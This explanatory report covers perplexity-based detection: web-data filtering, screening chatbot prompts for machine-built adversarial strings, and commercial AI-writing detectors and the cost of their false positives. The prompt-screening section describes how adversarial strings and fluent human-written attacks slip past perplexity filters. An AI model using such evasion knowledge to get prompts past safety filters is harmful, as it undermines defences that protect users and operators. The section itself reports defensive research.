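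Many of the rejected pages listed product names and specifications, and may originally have relied on pictures. This suggests the filter often rejected pages because of their type rather than because they were poorly written. Across topics, its scores correlated strongly with those of a program that checks whether text is in English (rank correlation of 0.86), and much less with those of a classifier that also used Wikipedia as its model of good text (0.38).

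Informal writing fared better than the blog comments in *CCNet*'s tail might suggest. All the filters generally favoured pages by individuals over pages by organisations, although Lucy and colleagues had predicted the opposite because organisations can pay for editors. This may be partly because businesses were behind many of the product pages, but the preference mostly remained when pages on the same topic were compared.

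### Screening prompts

Two studies tested whether perplexity can catch machine-built strings in prompts. One of them, *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023), used GPT-2 to score about 1,400 prompts containing such strings and about 175,000 ordinary prompts. Nearly 90% of the prompts with machine-built strings had a perplexity above 1,000. Some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher still. These were mostly single words or short phrases, especially ones containing code, mathematics, misspellings, odd symbols or a language other than English.

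The best single cutoff was about 1,000, which the misspelt four-word film review would exceed. A cutoff of 400 caught almost all the machine-built strings, but the published results imply that it also flagged roughly 260 of about 26,000 ordinary prompts. That is only 1% of the ordinary prompts, but it is not far below the total number of machine-built strings in the test, 359.

Adding length to the score removed nearly all these errors, because the machine-built strings made prompts long, whereas many of the ordinary prompts with huge scores were very short. A classifier that used both perplexity and length caught 355 of the 359 strings, and its published scores imply only one or two false alarms. But two-thirds of the ordinary prompts came from one collection of written instructions, so the error rate could be higher in real conversations. A one-word reply such as "yes" gets no score if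 it forms a single token.

Repetition can also give unnatural text a low score. Prompts that ended in a row of 20 exclamation marks had a perplexity below 18.

In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) had five chatbots each score prompts with their own probabilities. They tested one filter that averaged over the whole prompt and another that used windows of ten tokens. Both caught almost every machine-built string. The table shows how often the filters wrongly flagged ordinary instructions.

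| Scoring model | Flagged by whole-prompt score | Flagged by windowed score |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 11.1% | 14.8% |
| Falcon-Instruct | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| Guanaco | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| ChatGLM | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| MPT-Chat | 7.6% | 7.1% |
| Average | 6.3% | 8.9% |

The same instructions were up to six times as likely to be wrongly flagged under one model as under another. Even the lower average is a problem if machine-built strings are rare. If one prompt in 1,000 contained such a string and the filter caught them all, then at a false positive rate of 6.3%, about 63 of every 64 flagged prompts would contain none. Jain and colleagues consider rejecting that many ordinary requests untenable, and suggest sending flagged prompts to further checks instead.

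*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) found that both the average and the maximum perplexity varied so much between examples that any cutoff would produce many errors. Google's report *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that a perplexity filter worked extremely well on unreadable strings, but it also warned of false alarms on code, web addresses and mathematics. Fluent harmful text passes such filters, and Alon and Kamfonas's classifier missed all 23 human-written examples in its test.

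Newer methods look at the pattern of scores within a prompt. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* evaluates each token in context to mark the suspicious part of a prompt. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, argue that an isolated spike in a windowed score does not show what caused it. Their method tracks the entropy of the model's predictions through the prompt and raises an alarm only if the entropy stays high, so a single rare name or symbol should not trigger one.

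## Detectors in use: how far they still rely on perplexity and what their errors cost

GPTZero, Turnitin and Pangram, which sell some of the best-known detectors, now describe them as neural networks trained on human and machine writing. GPTZero started with perplexity and burstiness but says it stopped using them in autumn 2023. These detectors may therefore flag a text for reasons other than low perplexity. The chance that a flag is wrong depends on the detector and on how much of the writing it checks is machine-written.

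### How GPTZero moved away from perplexity

Edward Tian released GPTZero in January 2023, while a student at Princeton University, and reports that it had half a million users in the first week. According to *On the Generalization of Training-based ChatGPT Detection Methods* (2023), the detector measured perplexity with a fine-tuned version of GPT-2, regardless of which model had written the text. Its burstiness score was the standard deviation of the sentence perplexities. Tian links high perplexity to human writers, so the paper's statement that GPTZero flags text with high perplexity must be a mistake.

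Perplexity soon became a smaller part of the product. Tian's explanation already lists the two statistics together as one of seven indicators in an upgraded detector, alongside a text search and a neural network. Tian also wrote that the two statistics were the main method behind dozens of other detectors, including Copyleaks and Originality, but Tian competes with those companies and gave no evidence.

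GPTZero's public statements conflict about when it stopped using perplexity. In September 2025, its help page still listed perplexity and burstiness among the detector's features. By July 2026, the company had added a note that it had used neither since autumn 2023. The most likely explanation is that the company left the old description uncorrected when it updated the page, although outsiders cannot check this. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability* (2025) also describes GPTZero as using perplexity and burstiness, about a year and a half after the company says it dropped them.

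The help page also still includes an old rule of thumb that a perplexity above 85 is "more likely than not from a human source". Anyone who reversed the rule and took a score below 85 as a sign of machine writing would suspect most human writers, because human English prose averages between about 23 and 50 under GPT-2 in the published studies, although single sentences often score higher than whole texts.

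### What the companies disclose

The table gives each company's own description and its own estimate of how often it wrongly flags human text.

| Detector | Method, according to the company | Company's false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero 5.0 | Neural network trained on labelled text | Below 0.03% |
| Turnitin (AIW-2 model) | Transformer, a type of neural network, trained on academic and machine writing | 0.51% of documents |
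| Pangram | Transformer trained to classify text | About 0.01% |

GPTZero's technical report, *GPTZero* (Adam, Cui and colleagues, 2026), describes a network that estimates the probabilities that a document is human, AI or mixed, and also scores each sentence. With only two classes, a score of 50% could mean that a machine wrote half the text or that there is an even chance it wrote all of it. The mixed class removes this ambiguity. The report outlines the training data, but the company keeps the architecture and settings secret. Perplexity is still used in one training step. To make texts that might fool the detector, the researchers swap words in machine-written text, limiting how much the swaps raise perplexity so that the text stays fluent.

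Turnitin, which sells plagiarism software to schools and universities, explained its detector in terms of word probabilities from the start. In March 2023, its *AI writing FAQs UK* (2023) told teachers that ChatGPT picks highly probable words, that people write less predictably, and that its classifiers learn to detect the difference. Perplexity also measures how predictable text is, but a classifier can learn such differences without calculating it. In an August 2024 white paper, Turnitin (2024) said it had chosen a transformer because simple measures such as perplexity and burstiness miss many of the patterns that separate human from machine writing.

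Turnitin's white paper gives more detail about its detector than most companies publish. The network scores overlapping stretches of a few hundred words from 0 to 1, with each stretch starting one sentence after the previous one. A sentence's score is a weighted average of the scores of the stretches that contain it. Turnitin labels a document as AI-generated if more than 20% of its sentences score above a cutoff, and it does not process documents under 300 words.

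Pangram has rejected perplexity most openly. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) describes a transformer trained to distinguish human writing from AI-generated text. The model card *Pangram 3.1* (Emi, Thai and colleagues, 2026) describes the same general design. The company released Pangram 4 on 29 July 2026, according to eesel AI's *Pangram 4*.

In *Why Perplexity and Burstiness Fail to Detect AI* (Emi, 2025), Pangram's co-founder Bradley Emi objects that perplexity tests flag famous texts and learners' English as AI-written, that scores depend on the scoring model, and that makers of closed models may not release their probabilities. Emi has a commercial interest in these points, but independent studies support them. His main objection is that a perplexity test cannot improve with more data, whereas training has cut Pangram's false positive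 rate from 2% to 0.01%. This is slightly overstated, since more human texts from a genre would help to set the cutoff for that genre, though the test would still use only predictability.

Publishing the type of network a detector uses does not explain its decisions. In *Pangram Space* (Masrour, 2026), a Pangram engineer concedes that networks like the company's are often "black boxes". A network could also learn to treat predictable text as machine-like without anyone programming it to, as the detector in *MAGE* apparently did. However, Al Ali and colleagues found very weak average correlations (at most 0.2 in absolute value) between log-perplexity and the output of the detectors they tested, including the commercial Plagramme. This is independent evidence that some current detectors do not follow perplexity.

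The companies' error rates are harder to check. Turnitin tested its model on 719,877 student papers from before 2019, and its rate of 0.51% means it wrongly flagged about 3,700 of them. The sample is large and the right kind of writing, but Turnitin ran the test itself. GPTZero reports no false positives among 10,402 student essays, including 914 by learners of English. Even if the essays were all new to the detector, no errors in 914 would be compatible with a true rate of about 0.3% for learners, ten times the company's overall figure. Pangram's figure of one error in 10,000 is an estimate that its chief executive, Max Spero, gave to 404 Media (*Substackers say new AI detection tool is a witch hunt*).

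Developers keep false positive rates low partly by accepting that their detectors will miss more machine text. Turnitin's model caught 91% of documents in its standard test, but only 77% of those written by GPT-4 and 78% of those reworked by a paraphrasing tool. The company told NPR that avoiding false accusations matters more than catching all AI writing (*Teachers are using software to see if students used AI*, 2025).

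### An independent test of four detectors

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, first published in August 2025) compared Pangram, Originality, GPTZero and an open-source detector based on the language model RoBERTa. The study used 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, blogs, product and restaurant reviews, novels and résumés. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a counterpart to every passage.

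Each detector scores passages from 0 to 1. The table shows the errors at a cutoff of 0.5, with the lowest and highest miss rates among the four models. The last column describes the results after StealthGPT, a program that rewrites machine text to evade detectors, reworked the passages.

| Detector | Human passages flagged | Machine passages missed | Missed after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.0% | 1.3–2.7% | Few, slightly more for short passages |
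| Originality | 0.1% | 2.7–37.3% | About 5% of longer passages, up to 21% of short ones |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% | About half or more in most genres |
| RoBERTa | 95.0% | 0.5–1.8% | Many |

RoBERTa misses little machine-written text only because it labels nearly everything as machine-written. It is also a trained classifier, but its training examples came from GPT-2. Training a network on labelled text therefore does not guarantee accuracy.

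Originality's 37% was for Claude Opus 4, and it came mostly from a badly placed cutoff. Originality gave many of these passages low scores, but it scored the human passages even lower. When Jabarian and Imas chose the best cutoff for each genre, which was 0.003 for novels, Originality missed at most 4.5% of machine passages in any combination of genre and model. These results are somewhat optimistic because Jabarian and Imas tuned the cutoffs on the same passages they used for the test.

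The detectors made more errors on short passages. Of the passages under 50 words, Pangram wrongly flagged at most 2.5% in any genre and GPTZero at most 3.3%. GPTZero also missed many more of the machine-written ones than Pangram did, and its AUROC was as low as 0.78 for some combinations of genre and model, compared with 0.96 for Pangram. Originality returned no score for some of these passages, so Jabarian and Imas left it out of that comparison.

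They also propose that institutions start by capping false positives. A school might accept wrongly flagging one human text in 200, or 0.5%. It would then set each detector's cutoff to meet that cap on a sample of human texts and choose the detector that misses the least machine writing. This makes detectors comparable even though a score of 0.7 can mean different things in different products. Pangram was the only detector to meet a cap of 0.5% without losing accuracy. GPTZero and Originality did much better once the cap rose to 1%.

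A user cannot always meet a cap on false positives by raising the detector's cutoff. GPTZero's false positive rate was 0.7% at every cutoff from 0.1 to 0.9, because it gave nearly every passage a score close to 0 or 1. It scored the human passages it misclassified as almost certainly machine-written.

The study included no student essays, and all its human passages came from public collections. Companies may also have trained their detectors on those collections, which would make the detectors look more accurate than they are on new writing. A detector with a true false positive rate of about 0.15% could still produce no false positives in 1,992 passages, so the test cannot confirm Pangram's figure of one in 10,000.

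Later tests differ on which detector is best. Adam and colleagues, most of whom work or have worked for GPTZero, report that GPTZero's detector caught over 97% of machine texts in each of five genres, with under 1% false positives, and that Pangram caught fewer than 90% in some genres. A study from June 2026 in the *International Journal for Educational Integrity* found Pangram the most consistently accurate of four detectors on 160 academic papers. Pangram identified AI use in 37 of 40 papers that mixed human and machine writing, and in 37 of 40 that a person had rewritten from machine text.

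The low error rates of Pangram and GPTZero are not evidence that perplexity works, because both companies say their networks do not use it. Perplexity's failures on patents and learners' English also do not show that a trained classifier would fail on the same texts. The classifier would have to be tested on that kind of writing.

### How many flags are wrong

The false positive rate does not tell a person who has just received a flag how likely it is to be wrong. For that, one needs the share of flagged texts that are human:

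share of flags that are wrong = human texts flagged / (human texts flagged + machine texts flagged)

Suppose a school checks 1,000 essays, 100 of them written by machines, and the detector catches 90 of those. At a false positive rate of 5%, it also flags 45 of the 900 human essays, so a third of its 135 flags are wrong. At a rate of 0.5%, it flags four or five human essays, and about one flag in twenty is wrong. The next table adds a school where machines wrote only 10 of the 1,000 essays.

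| Machine-written essays | Caught | False positive rate | Human essays flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 5% | 45 | 33% |
| 100 | 90 | 0.5% | 4.5 | 5% |
| 10 | 9 | 5% | 49.5 | 85% |
| 10 | 9 | 0.5% | 5 | 35% |

The detector is equally accurate at both schools, but its flags are much less trustworthy at the more honest one.

A plain perplexity test can do far worse than this example. On the mixed genres of M4, a cutoff that flagged 5% of human texts would catch only an estimated 4% to 10% of machine texts. At the first school, that cutoff would wrongly flag 45 human essays and catch at most 10 machine-written ones. The false positive rate also differs between groups of writers. If the 900 human essays had resembled the TOEFL essays that Liang and colleagues tested in 2023, an average detector of that time would have flagged about 550 of them.

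Even a small false positive rate produces many errors when a detector is widely used. Turnitin's AI detector processed 38 million submissions in its first six weeks, according to THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (2023). The company later put that version's false positive rate at 0.7%, which would mean 70,000 wrong flags for every ten million human papers. Annie Chechitelli, Turnitin's chief product officer, acknowledged at the time that each false positive involves a real student.

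Detectors tend to wrongly flag the same human essays, as the seven in Liang and colleagues' study did, so a second detector helps less than it would if their errors were independent. With independent errors, two detectors that each wrongly flagged 5% of human essays would both flag only 0.25% of them.

### Writers who say a detector was wrong

Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience, sent a writing sample to a prospective client and learned that several detectors had flagged it as AI-written. McGraw says she wrote it all herself. In NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026), the client says that the results were not the deciding factor and that she chose another writer for experience and fit. McGraw was paid for the samples but believes she lost the chance to write the full book proposal because of the flags. She now avoids certain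 words and em dashes, and sometimes leaves out commas, hoping that the inconsistency will look human.

NPR does not name the detectors, so readers cannot tell whether perplexity contributed to the flags. The same is true of an earlier case in the report. In late 2022, the science blogger Janelle Shane tested passages from her own 2019 book, and one detector rated one of them machine-written with 98.7% confidence. Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that text from a model's training data can mislead detectors that measure predictability. This could explain Shane's result if the detector worked that way and its model was trained on her book, but it would not explain McGraw's, because her sample was unpublished.

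In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, Freddie deBoer describes how a reader accused him of using AI in a year-old post. The detector Pangram rated the passage as entirely AI-written, with high confidence, and gave the same result when deBoer ran the check himself. He says that no language model writes or edits anything he publishes. The repeated result shows that the detector is consistent, but it doesn't show that the rating is right. If his account is accurate, this is a false positive. Because the company behind Pangram rejects perplexity as a detection method, blaming the error on low perplexity would be a guess.

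Such disputes are hard to settle because usually neither side can prove its case. The Authors Guild, which represents writers, said in May 2026 that detectors create "an environment reminiscent of witch hunts". Editors have a problem too. Monthly submissions to the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* rose from about 1,100 in 2021 to twice that number by February 2023, and its editor, Neil Clarke, had to stop accepting them for a time. He does not screen manuscripts with detectors, but thinks some could help editors who check the findings.

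### What a perplexity score can support in a dispute

One measure of a flag's strength is the share of machine texts that the test flags divided by the share of human texts that it flags. In the example with a 5% false positive rate, this is 90% divided by 5%, or 18. Before the test, the odds that a machine wrote a given essay were 1 to 9. Multiplying them by 18 gives odds of 2 to 1 after a flag.

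For plain perplexity, the factor by which a flag multiplies the odds that a text is machine-written varies widely. On student essays and ChatGPT's versions of them, Hans and colleagues found that perplexity detected 88% of the machine texts at a false positive rate of 1%, so a flag would multiply the odds by 88. On M4's mixed genres, the estimates above imply that a flag would at most double the odds. A low score is strong evidence only if someone has tested the same scoring model and cutoff on similar writing, by similar writers and at a similar length. Without such a test, the score shows only that the text is predictable to that model.

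A detector's result can be a reason to ask for drafts, look at a document's editing history or talk to the writer. The Broward County school district in Florida uses Turnitin's detector to start conversations, not for grading, and Turnitin warns schools not to punish a student on the detector's result alone. GPTZero also recommends using its result to start a conversation.

Comparing the disputed text with the writer's earlier work can also help. If unpublished pieces from before ChatGPT, in the same genre and of similar length, have equally low perplexity under the same model, then predictable prose is normal for that writer. Published pieces are less suitable because the model may have memorised them. Higher perplexity in the disputed text would not clear the writer, since an unusual prompt or a rewriting tool can raise the perplexity of machine text.

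Calculating a text's perplexity cannot show whether a flag from Pangram or Turnitin is correct. If the score is low, a person's plain style could have caused both the score and a mistaken flag. The flag could also be correct when the score is ordinary, because the detector's network may have relied on other features of the text.

Clarke advises editors that "submissions should end in rejection, not an accusation". This protects a writer's reputation, but a wrong flag can still get their work rejected.
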